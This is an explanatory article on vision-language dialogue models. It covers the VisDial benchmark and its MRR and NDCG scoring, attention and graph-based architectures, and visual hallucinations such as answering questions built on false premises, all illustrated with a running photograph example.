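# How dialogue models combine conversation and images to write replies, and how those replies go wrong

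## Replying from an image and a conversation

Visual dialogue is holding a conversation about an image. For every reply, a program that does this, called a dialogue model, must combine what the speakers have already said with what the image shows. Chat assistants do this whenever a user uploads a photograph and asks more than one question about it. Such assistants use vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input and answer in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into an encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that processes and writes text, and a mechanism that connects the two.

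The standard statement of the task comes from Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*. The model receives an image I, a dialogue history H and a new question Qₜ, and has to give the answer Aₜ. The history consists of a caption C and all the earlier questions with their answers:

H = (C, (Q₁, A₁), …, (Qₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁))

If the conversation history H is empty, the task becomes visual question answering (VQA), where each question stands alone. *Enabling Harmonious Human-Machine Interaction with Visual-Context Augmented Dialogue System* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a second branch of the field, in which a video replaces the image I and the model must also follow movement over time.

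For example, a photograph might show a woman holding a red umbrella, with a brown dog sitting beside her. A user asks "Is there an animal?", and the model replies that there is a dog. The user then asks "What colour is it?" The first exchange shows that "it" means the dog, so the right answer is "brown". Given only the photograph and the second question, a model could just as well take "it" to mean the umbrella and answer "red".

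The user's third question is "What is written on its collar?" The word "its" again depends on the history, but the question also assumes that the dog has a collar, and it doesn't. This assumption is a false premise, something in the question that is not true of the image. A grounded reply, one whose claims the image supports, has to tell the user that the dog has no collar. The language prior, which is what a model predicts from text statistics alone, makes this difficult. Writing on dog collars is usually a name or a telephone number, so "Max" is a plausible continuation whatever the photograph shows.

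### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model computes with sequences of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, so the image must also be converted into vectors. Das and colleagues used a single vector for the whole picture, which mixes the dog and the umbrella together. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) first ran an object detector, which proposes boxes around likely objects. The model averages the detector's internal measurements inside each box into a vector of 2,048 numbers, called a region feature. In *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog*, Murahari, Batra and colleagues (2019) kept the 36 strongest boxes per image and added each box's position and the share of the image it covers to its vector.

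The other common choice is to divide the image into patches, which are small squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 vectors. A vector for one patch or one region is called a visual token. Vo explains that regions give a short list of probable objects, which suits questions about particular things, but they can miss the wider scene, while patches cover everything. In the umbrella photograph, a good detector would return boxes for the woman, the umbrella and the dog. With patches, the dog would be spread over a dozen squares or more, some of them showing bare fur at its neck, but neither method would produce a token that stands for "no collar".

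The model then needs a way to draw on the tokens that bear on a given word. Attention does this, and Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form that later models took over:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each row of Q is a query, a vector that the model computes from the position it is updating, such as the word "it". From every token it can attend to, the model computes a key, which goes into K, and a value, which goes into V. It takes the dot product of the query and each key to get one score per token, which is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of components in each query or key vector. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by √d keeps the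 scores from getting too large. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

Suppose the scaled scores for "it" are 0 for the woman, 1 for the umbrella and 3 for the dog. The softmax gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the output is mostly the dog's value. The dog's key gets the high score only if the query already contains information from the first exchange, which is why the model has to combine the history and the image internally.

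Because the weights always sum to 1, attention returns a blend even when nothing matches the word. For "collar", the three scores might all be near 0, and the formula would then return an even blend of woman, umbrella and dog. The rest of the network would have to detect from that blend that the collar is missing.

### The Visual Dialog dataset

Das and colleagues released the VisDial dataset along with the task, and most work on visual dialogue used it for several years. They paired workers on Amazon's crowd-work site, Mechanical Turk, in live chats of ten questions each. One worker saw only a caption and asked questions to imagine the scene better, while the other saw the image and answered. Version 0.9 has 1,232,870 question-answer pairs about 123,287 images from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The abstract of the conference paper, *Visual Dialog* (2017), lists about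 140,000 images and 1.4 million pairs, which was the planned size of the finished dataset.

The VisDial team hid the image from the questioner to avoid a bias in the older VQA dataset, where people wrote questions while looking at the picture and so tended to ask about things in it. Answering "yes" to every VQA question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy without the image. In VisDial, only 47% of the yes-or-no answers are "yes". Because questioners can't see the image, they also ask things that can't be answered from it, so the dataset contains many answers such as "I can't tell".

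Few VisDial questions depend on the earlier turns. Das and colleagues found pronouns in 38% of the questions and 98% of the dialogues, and concluded that a model would have to work out what those pronouns refer to. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, checked this by showing people 885 questions with the image but without the earlier turns. The participants needed the history for 97 questions (11%) and could answer 67% confidently from the image alone. Many of the pronouns refer to nothing, as in "Is it sunny?" Questions that need the history, like "What colour is it?" in the umbrella scene, are therefore a small part of the data, so a good average score on VisDial is weak evidence that a model can handle them.

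Each question comes with 100 candidate answers, which include the human's own answer, the answers to 50 similar questions about other images, the 30 most common answers in the dataset, and random answers to fill the remaining places. Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, distinguish two kinds of model. A discriminative model only learns to rank the candidates and cannot produce an answer of its own. A generative model writes its answer word by word. To test it on the same list, researchers rank the candidates by the probability the model assigns to each.

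In the first experiments the discriminative models did clearly better than the generative ones, but Das and colleagues doubted that the gap meant much. A model trained on candidate lists can learn regularities in how the lists were built. Outside the benchmark there is no list to choose from, and current VLMs generate their replies.

At every round of the test, the model receives the human answers to the earlier questions, not its own. If it gets the first question wrong, that answer does not carry into the second round, so the test cannot show snowballing, where an early error grows as later replies treat it as fact.

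### Scoring a ranked list

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), one of the two main scores reported on VisDial, depends only on where the model ranks the human's answer. An answer at rank r scores 1/r, and MRR is the average over all questions, so ranking the human's answer first counts heavily. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (2020) gives the example of a model that ranks five human answers first and five tenth, for an MRR of 0.55. A model that ranks all ten second gets 0.50, even though its average rank is better (2 versus 5.5).

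MRR also counts one answer as right and the other 99 as wrong, but Schwartz (2021) observes in *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog* that "yeah" and "yes" mean the same thing. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) adds that the workers who answer keep to a style. If a worker likes full sentences and wrote "Yes, I can see a dog", a model that ranks plain "Yes" first scores lower.

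The second score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives credit for every acceptable answer. It needs a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the dataset's makers collected these for a subset of the questions. According to Murahari and colleagues, the relevance is the share of four annotators who marked the candidate correct. That cannot be the whole story, since Agarwal and colleagues found three levels in the training data and six in the validation data. With relᵢ for the relevance of the candidate at rank i, the model's list earns

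DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to K

and NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order. K is the number of candidates that at least one annotator marked correct, as *Making History Matter* (2019) specifies.

Suppose the human answer to "What colour is it?" is "It is brown", and the annotators gave 1 to "It is brown", 1 to "Brown", 0.5 to "Tan" and 0 to the other 97 candidates. K is then 3, and the best order scores 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + 0.5/log₂4 = 1 + 0.63 + 0.25 = 1.88. Two models might score as follows.

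| Model | First three candidates | Reciprocal rank | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is brown; Red; White | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| B | Brown; Tan; It is brown | 0.33 | 1.82 | 0.97 |

Model A does better on one score and model B on the other, and the same conflict appeared in practice. When Murahari and colleagues trained their 2019 model further on the relevance scores, its NDCG on the validation set rose from 64.9 to 75.2 (out of 100) and its MRR fell from 69.1 to 52.2. They found that answers such as "can't tell", which are rarely completely wrong, often get high relevance scores. The problem is partly noise in those scores. Agarwal and colleagues report that annotators gave the original human answer a relevance of 0 in about a fifth of the training questions.

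Neither number measures how much a model relied on the image. Murahari and colleagues also trained a model that received the history and the question but no picture. It reached an NDCG of 57.3 and an MRR of 64.4, level with several published systems that did have the picture. A model can therefore score fairly well on this dataset without the picture, by using the caption, a few earlier answers and a good language prior.

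### Visual hallucination

A model that writes its own replies can produce visual hallucinations, which are objects, attributes or relations that a reply asserts but the image does not support. Ranking scores do not measure these errors. In the umbrella scene, "There is a cat next to the dog" adds an object, and "The dog is black" gives a real object the wrong attribute. "The dog is holding the umbrella" gets a relation wrong, although the dog and the umbrella are both in the image. Relations need their own category because a check of objects and attributes one at a time would pass that sentence. The reply "Max" to the collar question asserts that there is a collar with writing on it, without mentioning either.

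The word "hallucination" has had several meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces it from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, to summarisation, where it came to cover any statement the source does not support, even a true one. Summarisation researchers separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. In work on question answering, the word often means any factual error. For images, early classifications listed wrong objects and wrong attributes. A later benchmark, HallusionBench, sorted errors by cause, separating cases where the language prior overrides the visual evidence from cases where the model misperceives the image. "Max" would probably be the first kind of error, and calling a brown dog in deep shade "black"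 would probably be the second.

Liu and colleagues propose one definition of hallucination to cover all of these. An evaluator first chooses a reference world, which sets what counts as true, and a policy for handling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

In visual dialogue, the image is the reference and takes precedence over any conflicting information. If someone has edited the photograph to make a dog green, the grounded answer to a question about its colour is "green". Definitions of hallucination differ on "unknown" claims, which the image neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark that the dog is three years old. Liu and colleagues would not call that remark a hallucination, but it is one under the wider definition, which requires support. Two evaluators could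 therefore report different error rates for the same replies, even if they used the same scoring method.

Errors about world knowledge differ from visual errors. If the model calls a spaniel a poodle, the error is visual, because the image contradicts the reply. If the model names the breed correctly but says that spaniels usually live for forty years, the error is about world knowledge, and no photograph could have prevented it. Making a model depend more on the image can help with the first error but not the second.

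### Replies that contain images

Some systems also reply with pictures. *Multimodal Dialogue Response Generation* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early one, Divter, which combines two models. The first reads the conversation and writes an ordinary reply, a description of an image to send, or both. The second turns the description into a 16 by 16 grid of codes, which a decoder renders as a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The team split the work this way because conversations with shared photographs are scarce, while text conversations and captioned images are plentiful, so most of each model's training could be done separately. In a human evaluation against the text-only system DialoGPT, Divter did no better with text alone, winning 34% of comparisons and losing 36%. With pictures, it won 54% and lost 27%.

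Divter handles incoming pictures the same way, replacing each one with a description before the dialogue model starts. If the description of the umbrella scene mentions a dog but not its bare neck, the model has no information it can use to correct the question about the collar.

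## Cross-attention between question, history and image

In cross-attention, the text supplies the queries and the visual tokens supply the keys and values, so the words determine which parts of the image reach the reply. In the umbrella scene, a query computed only from "What colour is it?" contains nothing that favours one object. If the woman, the umbrella and the dog all score 0, each gets a third of the attention, and the output is an even blend of the three. If the query also contains the earlier exchange about the dog, the scores might be 0, 0 and 2. Since e² is about 7.39, the dog's weight is then 7.39 / (1 + 1 + 7.39), or about 0.79, and the other two get about 0.11 each.

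Between 2017 and about 2023, researchers tried several ways of getting the history into that query.

### From the history to the image

The memory network that Das and colleagues released with VisDial attended to earlier exchanges but used one vector for the whole image. Lu, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Best of Both Worlds*, added attention over the image. Their model receives 49 image vectors (one for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid), a vector q for the question and a vector hᵢ for each earlier exchange, counting the caption as an exchange. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time, produces the text vectors. The model then scores each exchange against the question:

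zᵢ = wᵀ tanh(W_h hᵢ + W_q q)

Here w, W_h and W_q are learned. This formula adds the two vectors, where Vaswani and colleagues take their dot product. The softmax and weighted sum work as before and produce the attended history. For "What colour is it?", most of the weight should fall on the exchange about the dog. The model joins the attended history to q and uses the pair as the query over the 49 image cells. A last layer combines the question, the attended history and the attended image into one vector, which the model uses to rank answers or write one.

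On VisDial v0.9, this raised MRR (out of 100) from 52.6 to 53.9 for models that write answers and from 59.7 to 61.4 for models that rank them. Lu and colleagues also trained the writing model to produce answers that a separate ranking model scored highly, which raised the writing model's MRR to 54.7.

In that design the history guides attention over the image, but the image never guides attention over the history. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Are You Talking to Me?*, let each input guide the others, which they called sequential co-attention:

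1. The question guides attention over the image.
2. The question and the attended image guide attention over the history.
3. The attended image and history guide attention over the words of the question.
4. The attended question and history guide a second pass over the image.

The second pass is necessary because the model makes the first before using the history. In the umbrella scene, the first pass would return the even blend, and the second could pick out the dog. The model joins the three attended vectors, and an LSTM generates the answer.

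This encoder scored an MRR of 54.1, barely above the 53.9 of Lu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues then added adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell human answers from generated ones and the dialogue model is rewarded for answers that pass as human. That raised the MRR to 55.8, a far larger gain than co-attention had brought over the encoder of Lu and colleagues.

### Going back to an earlier turn

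A model can also reuse its earlier attention. *Visual Reference Resolution using Attention Memory for Visual Dialog* (2017) describes a model that stores the attention weights from each turn, retrieves the set most relevant to the new question and merges it with a newly computed set. The model beat earlier ones by about 16 percentage points on synthetic dialogues where resolving references matters, but by only about 2 points on VisDial.

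Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Recursive Visual Attention in Visual Dialog*, replaced the blend of stored weights with a search backwards through the conversation. The inputs are 36 region features, the question and the history. For question t, the model first decides whether the question is clear enough to locate something in the image. If it is, the model computes attention from that question alone. If not, the model picks the most closely related earlier exchange, p, and repeats the procedure there. It then mixes the two results:

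attention(t) = λ × (attention from question t alone) + (1 − λ) × attention(p)

The model computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the question. The search ends at a clear question, or at the caption if there is none.

"What colour is it?" is unclear on its own, so the model should go back to "Is there an animal?" Suppose the attention weights for that earlier question are 0.05 for the woman, 0.05 for the umbrella and 0.90 for the dog, and λ is 0.2. The dog's final weight is 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 0.90, which is again about 0.79.

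Whether to go back and where to go are all-or-nothing choices, and ordinary training cannot pass gradients through them. Niu and colleagues used Gumbel sampling, in which the model makes a hard choice when it computes an answer but is trained with the gradient of a smooth approximation.

The exchange the model chooses depends on the earlier answers. In one dialogue, the answer to a question about a cord was "No", and the next question was "Is it black?" The model skipped the cord exchange and used the one before it. When the researchers changed "No" to "Yes", the model linked "it" to the cord, and its attention and answer also changed. A false answer earlier in a conversation can therefore change which part of the image the model uses.

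Niu and colleagues judged the attention reasonable for 89% of ambiguous questions when the model used the recursion, compared with 56% when the attention came from the question alone. The recursion improved answers much less, raising MRR on VisDial v0.9 from 65.5 to 66.3, while replacing grid cells with object regions added 2.0 points.

One likely reason is that few VisDial questions need the history (11% in the test by Agarwal and colleagues). If the recursion corrects the attention on a third of those, it affects fewer than 4% of all questions. The 11% figure is roughly consistent with Niu and colleagues' finding that 62% of dialogues need at least one reference resolved. If each of ten questions independently had an 11% chance of needing the history, about 69% of dialogues would contain at least one that did.

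A model can score well without storing old attention weights. The model in *Dual Attention Networks for Visual Reference Resolution in Visual Dialog* (2019) computes its attention from scratch, using the text of the history. It reached an NDCG of 57.6 on the VisDial v1.0 test set, compared with 55.6 for recursive attention.

### Transformers with many inputs

All of these designs apply attention in a fixed order, which leaves out some combinations of inputs. A transformer, a stack of layers built around the dot-product attention of Vaswani and colleagues, can let every input attend to every other. With an image, a question and a history, each layer then has nine attention operations, including three in which an input attends to itself. If each operation has its own learned weights, a layer with vectors of 512 numbers needs 28.4 million parameters.

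*Efficient Attention Mechanism for Visual Dialog that can Handle All the Interactions* (Nguyen, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reduced this to 2.38 million with a model called LTMI (Light-weight Transformer for Many Inputs). A standard transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head uses learned matrices to project the vectors into a smaller space. LTMI has no such matrices and instead cuts each vector of 512 numbers into four slices of 128, one for each head.

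For each word of the question, LTMI attends separately to the image, the history and the question itself. It joins the three results into 1,536 numbers, which a learned matrix reduces to 512. It does the same for each image region and each earlier exchange. Each of the three inputs has its own matrix, and together these matrices hold about 2.36 million parameters, nearly all of the layer's total. After two such layers, the model condenses the image and the question into one vector each and uses both to rank or write answers.

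LTMI scored an NDCG of 60.9 on the v1.0 test set, against a previous best of 57.6 for a single model. Its MRR was 60.7, below the 63.2 of the previous NDCG leader, so a higher NDCG again came with a lower MRR. Stopping training at the best MRR gave an MRR of 64.1 and an NDCG of 59.0. A full-size transformer with separate weights for each pair of inputs scored an NDCG of only 55.1, so the extra parameters did not help on this dataset.

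Nguyen and colleagues also compared LTMI with earlier designs that another team had rebuilt with object-region features. These are the scores on the v1.0 validation set:

| Model | NDCG, ranking | MRR, ranking | NDCG, writing | MRR, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 55.1 | 60.4 | 57.0 | 47.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | 57.8 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 49.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 57.7 | 62.9 | 59.2 | 49.6 |
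| LTMI | 62.7 | 62.3 | 63.6 | 50.7 |

With the same kind of image features, four-step co-attention does no better at ranking than the simpler route from history to image. LTMI's advantage is mostly in NDCG.

Video adds more inputs. *Multimodal Transformer Networks for End-to-End Video-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (Le, Sahoo and colleagues, 2019) introduces MTN, a model that receives a caption, the history, a question, and visual and audio features from successive stretches of a video. MTN writes the reply one word at a time, and in each layer the partial reply attends in turn to itself, the history, the caption, the question, the audio and the visual features.

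A second part of MTN uses the question to attend to the audio and visual features before the model writes the reply, so the features it passes on already favour relevant moments. During training, this part has to reproduce the question from those features. Le and colleagues also cut off the target reply at a random word about half the time, because at test time the model always works from an unfinished reply. They trained on 7,659 dialogues from a public competition, DSTC7. The larger version of MTN beat the best earlier entries on every metric, all of which measure word overlap with a human reply.

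### Pretrained encoders

The models described so far learned to connect words and images mostly from the dialogue data itself, whereas ViLBERT learned this beforehand from other data. It has one transformer stream for text and one for image regions, with layers in which each stream attends to the other. To adapt it to VisDial, Murahari and colleagues started the text stream from BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. They then trained the whole model on captioned web images and VQA questions, and finally on VisDial. The adapted model beat earlier published results by more than one point on both NDCG and MRR. Its MRR on the validation set was 69.1, compared with 62.3 for LTMI, although Nguyen and colleagues had tuned LTMI for NDCG.

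This model can only rank candidate answers. *The Dialog Must Go On* (2022) describes a model that writes its own answers, using a ViLBERT encoder joined to a 12-layer text decoder based on BERT. The decoder generates the answer from the vectors produced by both of the encoder's streams.

According to *VD-GR* (2023), the adapted ViLBERT became the standard baseline for VisDial. Other models, such as VD-BERT, process text and image regions in a single stream and mix them with ordinary self-attention. *VD-GR* inserts graph networks between BERT layers. Current VLMs still mix text and images either through self-attention or through dedicated cross-attention layers.

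### Adding retrieved knowledge

An assistant that helps people find products or places also needs facts that are in neither the image nor the conversation. If the user in the umbrella scene asked what the umbrella costs, the system would have to look up the price. *Dual Semantic Knowledge Composed Multimodal Dialog Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system for places like restaurants and shopping malls, following earlier work on fashion shopping. The system's knowledge base holds pictures of each place and attribute-value pairs such as "location: Orchard Road".

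The system retrieves the entries for places that the conversation names, along with every entry whose stored picture is similar enough to the user's to pass a threshold. It then feeds the retrieved facts, the conversation and the image vectors into BART, a pretrained language model. For questions such as which hotels are near a park, the system also follows links from one entry to another and adds the resulting chains of facts at a later stage.

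Cross-attention then extracts information for the reply. The queries are a set of learned vectors, and the combined conversation, image and facts supply the keys and values. During training, the same queries also attend to the human reply, and the training objective makes the two results more similar. This is the same weighted sum that picked out the dog, so it can select only from the facts that retrieval supplied. If the picture search returned the wrong umbrella, the attention could select that umbrella's price as easily as the right one's.

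### When nothing in the image matches

The softmax makes the weights sum to 1 and discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so scores of 5, 5 and 5 and scores of −5, −5 and −5 both give weights of one third each. The rest of the network therefore can't use the weights alone to distinguish three good matches from three bad ones.

"What is written on its collar?" causes a less obvious problem. The history links "its" to the dog, so the scores might again be 0, 0 and 2, which gives the dog 0.79 of the attention. The dog's region is the right place to look for a collar, but the weights are the same whether or not there is one, so they don't show whether the question's premise is true. The recursive model of Niu and colleagues has the same limitation, because its search always ends with a softmax over the regions.

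A designer can add an extra vector that stands for "no match" and gets a share of the attention. If it scored 2 and the three objects scored −1 each, it would take about 0.87 of the weight. The model would still have to learn when to score it highly, which requires training on questions about things that are not in the image.

Even when the attention weights look sensible, the image may have little influence on the answer. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the last layer receives the question and the attended history alongside the attended image. If the text alone predicts the answer well, the layer can learn to rely mostly on the text. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Text-visual Mutual Dependency for Multi-modal dialog Generation*, note that giving a model visual features does not guarantee that it uses them. To address this, they generated five replies and reranked them,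 partly by how well each one matched the image. This raised BLEU-4, a measure of word sequences shared with the human reply, only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.22.

### Tests without the image or the history

In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) tested how well a model could answer from the question alone, without the image or the history. They averaged the word vectors of each question and each answer, then used canonical correlation analysis to find projections that make matching questions and answers correlate as strongly as possible. The model has about 180,000 parameters and trains in two seconds, while one of the neural models in their comparison took about 200,000 seconds.

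On VisDial v0.9, the method of Massiceti and colleagues gave the human answer an average rank comparable to those from neural models that write answers, which ranged from 14.2 to 16.8. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the method put the human answer in its top ten for 58% of questions, against about 72% for the best of those models. Models trained to rank candidate answers did far better, with Wu and colleagues' model achieving an average rank of 4.5. Massiceti and colleagues argue that the ranks understate their method. For the question "Can you see any passengers?", for example, it ranked "No" first and the human answer, "Not really", 38th.

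They also tried online demonstrations of two published neural models with questions unrelated to the picture. For a photograph of a man and a woman sitting in front of a mural, they asked "How old is the baby?" and got "About 2 years old", and asked "How many cows are there?" and got "Three". Both questions have a false premise, as in the dog's collar example, and the answers are what a language prior would produce.

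The video task has a similar weakness, in that a high score is weak evidence that a model used the video. *Reactive Multi-Stage Feature Fusion for Multimodal Dialogue Modeling* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2019) scored replies with CIDEr, which compares their wording with human replies and gives more weight to rare words. Its model scored 1.046 with text alone and 0.958 with audio and visual features added. Repeating the question as the answer scored 0.637, not far below the official baseline's 0.790.

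A model can also use the history as a shortcut. VisDial's answerers keep to a style, so a model can learn from "Yes, there is a dog" that the next answer will probably be a full sentence, and rank "It is brown" above "Brown" without using the image. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* argues for removing the direct path from history to answer, so that the history only clarifies the question. A group of models that followed the paper's two principles and also trained on the relevance scores reached an NDCG of 74.9.

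LTMI allows a partial test of the argument for removing the direct path from history to answer. Its history can reach the answer through the question and image vectors, or directly, as a separate summary in the last step. Adding the summary changed NDCG from 60.9 to 61.1 on the test set and from 62.7 to 62.4 on the validation set. Nguyen and colleagues took these small differences as evidence against the argument. But in both versions, earlier layers had already mixed the history into the question and image vectors, so the comparison can't show how much the model relied on the style of earlier answers.

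## Graph modules for objects and dialogue turns

In plain attention, every word can draw on every region and every earlier turn, and the model uses their vectors to compute how much weight to give each one. A graph makes some of those connections explicit. Its nodes stand for objects, words or turns, and its edges join related nodes. In the umbrella scene, an edge could join the exchange about the dog to the dog's region. Without an edge to the umbrella, that exchange can change the dog's vector but not the umbrella's. Edges can also have labels such as "inside" or "overlaps", which let the model treat each relation differently.

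The edges can come from a separate program, such as a grammar parser, or from the model itself. Researchers tried both for visual dialogue, mostly between 2019 and 2024.

### One round of message passing

In message passing, each node updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. In 2019, Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Visual Dialogs with Structural and Partial Observations*, wrote one round as two steps:

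mᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over the neighbours j of node i

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the vector of node i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j. The function M produces the message from each neighbour, and U combines the total message mᵢ with the old vector to give the new one, hᵢ′. Self-attention is roughly the case where all nodes are neighbours, the softmax supplies the weights, and M computes the values. Adding a graph therefore means removing some of those connections, labelling the ones that remain, or both.

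Suppose each vector has three components, for "animal", "brown" and "mentioned in the conversation". The dog's node starts as (1, 1, 0), and the node for the earlier turn, in which the model replied that there is a dog, starts as (1, 0, 1). An edge of weight 0.5 joins them. If M passes on the neighbour's vector unchanged and U adds the message to the old vector, one round gives:

dog: (1, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0, 1) = (1.5, 1, 0.5)

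turn: (1, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 1, 0) = (1.5, 0.5, 1)

The dog's third component is now 0.5, while the umbrella, which has no edge to the turn, still has 0 there. When the user asks "What colour is it?", a query for something already mentioned will match the dog better than the umbrella. The dog's vector also contains the answer, "brown". (Real vectors have hundreds of components, and none of them has such a tidy meaning.)

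Each additional round carries information one edge further. If another edge of weight 0.5 joins the woman to the dog, her third component is 0 after the first round and 0.25 after the second, although no one has mentioned her. After many rounds, neighbouring vectors become too similar to tell apart, which is called over-smoothing. *VD-GR* tested one to four graph layers, and two gave the best MRR.

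### Turns and whole inputs as nodes

Also in 2019, *Factor Graph Attention*, by Schwartz, Yu and colleagues, made each input a node and connected every node to every other. The 23 inputs are ten questions, ten answers, the caption, the image and the list of candidate answers. Each node holds attention weights over its parts, which are words for a sentence and 49 grid cells for the image. The model scores each part by adding a term for the part's content to messages from the other inputs. Each message depends on how similar the part is to the words or cells in the input that sent it. For example, the word "dog" in an earlier answer would raise the score of the image cells that show the dog. Unlike co-attention, the model does not have to start with one of the inputs.

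This model reached an MRR of 65.3 on VisDial v0.9, compared with 64.1 for the best earlier model. It takes the candidate answers as an input, which a model that writes its own replies can't do. Without them, the MRR fell to 62.9, while removing attention over the history lowered it only to 64.5.

Zheng and colleagues' graph has a node for the caption, one for each earlier exchange and one for the missing answer, which starts out as the current question combined with the image. The data don't label which turns are relevant to which, so the model must infer the edges. It compares the nodes' vectors to get edge weights, sends messages to the answer node, and then recomputes the weights because that node has changed. This follows expectation-maximisation, a standard method for problems with missing values. After three rounds, the model compares the answer node with the 100 candidates. Its MRR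 on v0.9 was 62.9, below the 64.0 of Wu and colleagues' model, which has no graph.

### Objects and words as nodes

*Context-Aware Graph Inference with Knowledge Distillation for Visual Dialog* (Guo, Wang and Wang, 2020) describes a context-aware graph (CAG) in which each node joins a detected object to a summary of the dialogue history. The edges depend on the question. In every round of message passing, the model attends to the words of the question, uses the result to score all pairs of objects, and passes messages to each object only from its highest-scoring neighbours. The edges have a direction, so the node for a woman can receive a message from the node for a dog without sending one back. In the examples that Guo and colleagues plotted, attention usually started on the word for the target object, moved to words for related objects, and ended on words for attributes or relations.

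The best setting was eight neighbours and three rounds. With fewer neighbours, too little information reached each object, and with 16 or all 36, irrelevant messages lowered the score. Guo and colleagues also found that removing the history raised one of the two main metrics, NDCG, from 58.1 to 61.2 on the v1.0 validation set, but lowered the other, MRR, from 64.6 to 61.9. They then trained the full model to match both the human answers and the image-only model's answer probabilities, which gave an NDCG of 59.3 and an MRR of 65.4.

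Two other designs from 2020 relate objects to each other. DualVD links every pair of objects and uses a pretrained model to encode their relation. The knowledge-bridge graph network (KBGN) uses graph edges to link the image and the text. On the v1.0 test set, DualVD, CAG and KBGN reached NDCGs of 56.3, 56.6 and 57.6, with MRRs between 63.2 and 64.1. LTMI uses no graph, and its version with the best MRR reached an NDCG of 59.0 and an MRR of 64.1.

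Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GoG*, added graphs to LTMI itself. They stacked three, each feeding the next:

1. In the history graph, the nodes are earlier turns. An edge joins two turns if a coreference tool, a program that finds expressions for the same thing, links a phrase in one to a phrase in the other.
2. In the question graph, the nodes are words and the edges come from a grammar parser. The model attaches a summary of the history graph to every word.
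3. In the image graph, the nodes are 100 object regions. The edges have 11 types based on the positions of the boxes, such as "inside" and "overlap", and boxes that are far apart have no edge. The model attaches a summary of the question graph to every region.

Within each graph, the model computes dot-product attention only over a node's neighbours, and the edge type raises or lowers the score. In the umbrella scene, when the user asks about the collar, the history graph should link "What colour is it?" to "Is there an animal?" The tool takes only the caption and the questions as input, so it would have to connect "it" with "an animal" without the reply about the dog.

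The three graphs raised LTMI's NDCG for written answers from 61.6 to 62.6 and its MRR from 50.4 to 51.3. Chen and colleagues also showed three judges 100 replies from each model. At least two judges thought a human had written the reply in 64 cases with the graphs and 53 without. For ranking on the test set, the graphs raised MRR from 61.2 to 63.1 but lowered NDCG from 60.7 to 60.4.

### Graphs inside pretrained models

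*VD-GR* uses the same three kinds of graph but alternates graph layers with the layers of the adapted ViLBERT. The pretrained layers let everything attend to everything, while the graph layers handle structure within the image, the question and the history. VD-GR connects the three graphs with hub nodes. Each hub node is a weighted sum of all the nodes in one graph and has an edge to every node in the next. The hub nodes pass information from the image to the history, from the history to the question, and from the question back to the image.

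The model averages the output of the graph layers with the vectors from the pretrained layers. When the researchers used only the graph output for the nodes' positions, NDCG on the validation set fell from 64.3 to 56.7. The graph layers were therefore a useful addition to the pretrained vectors but a poor replacement for them.

In 2024, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Structure-Aware Multimodal Sequential Learning for Visual Dialog*, built the graph into cross-attention. Their model connects a pretrained image encoder to Flan-T5, a pretrained language model, through a smaller block in which learned vectors supply the queries. A matrix A that holds the edges of the graph changes the keys:

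softmax(Q(Kᵀ ⊙ A) / √d) V

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A missing edge puts zeros in the keys. A key of zeros gives a score of 0, which the softmax still turns into a positive weight. If a connected item scores 2 and an unconnected one scores 0, the unconnected item still gets about 0.12 of the attention. GoG avoids this by leaving unconnected nodes out of the softmax.

Kim and colleagues tested the model mainly on COMET, a dataset of conversations about a user's photo collection. Each conversation draws on 100 pictures with details such as time and place, grouped into events, days and trips. The dataset includes this structure, so no parser has to infer it. The model tracked what the user had asked for completely correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for an earlier system based on GPT-2.

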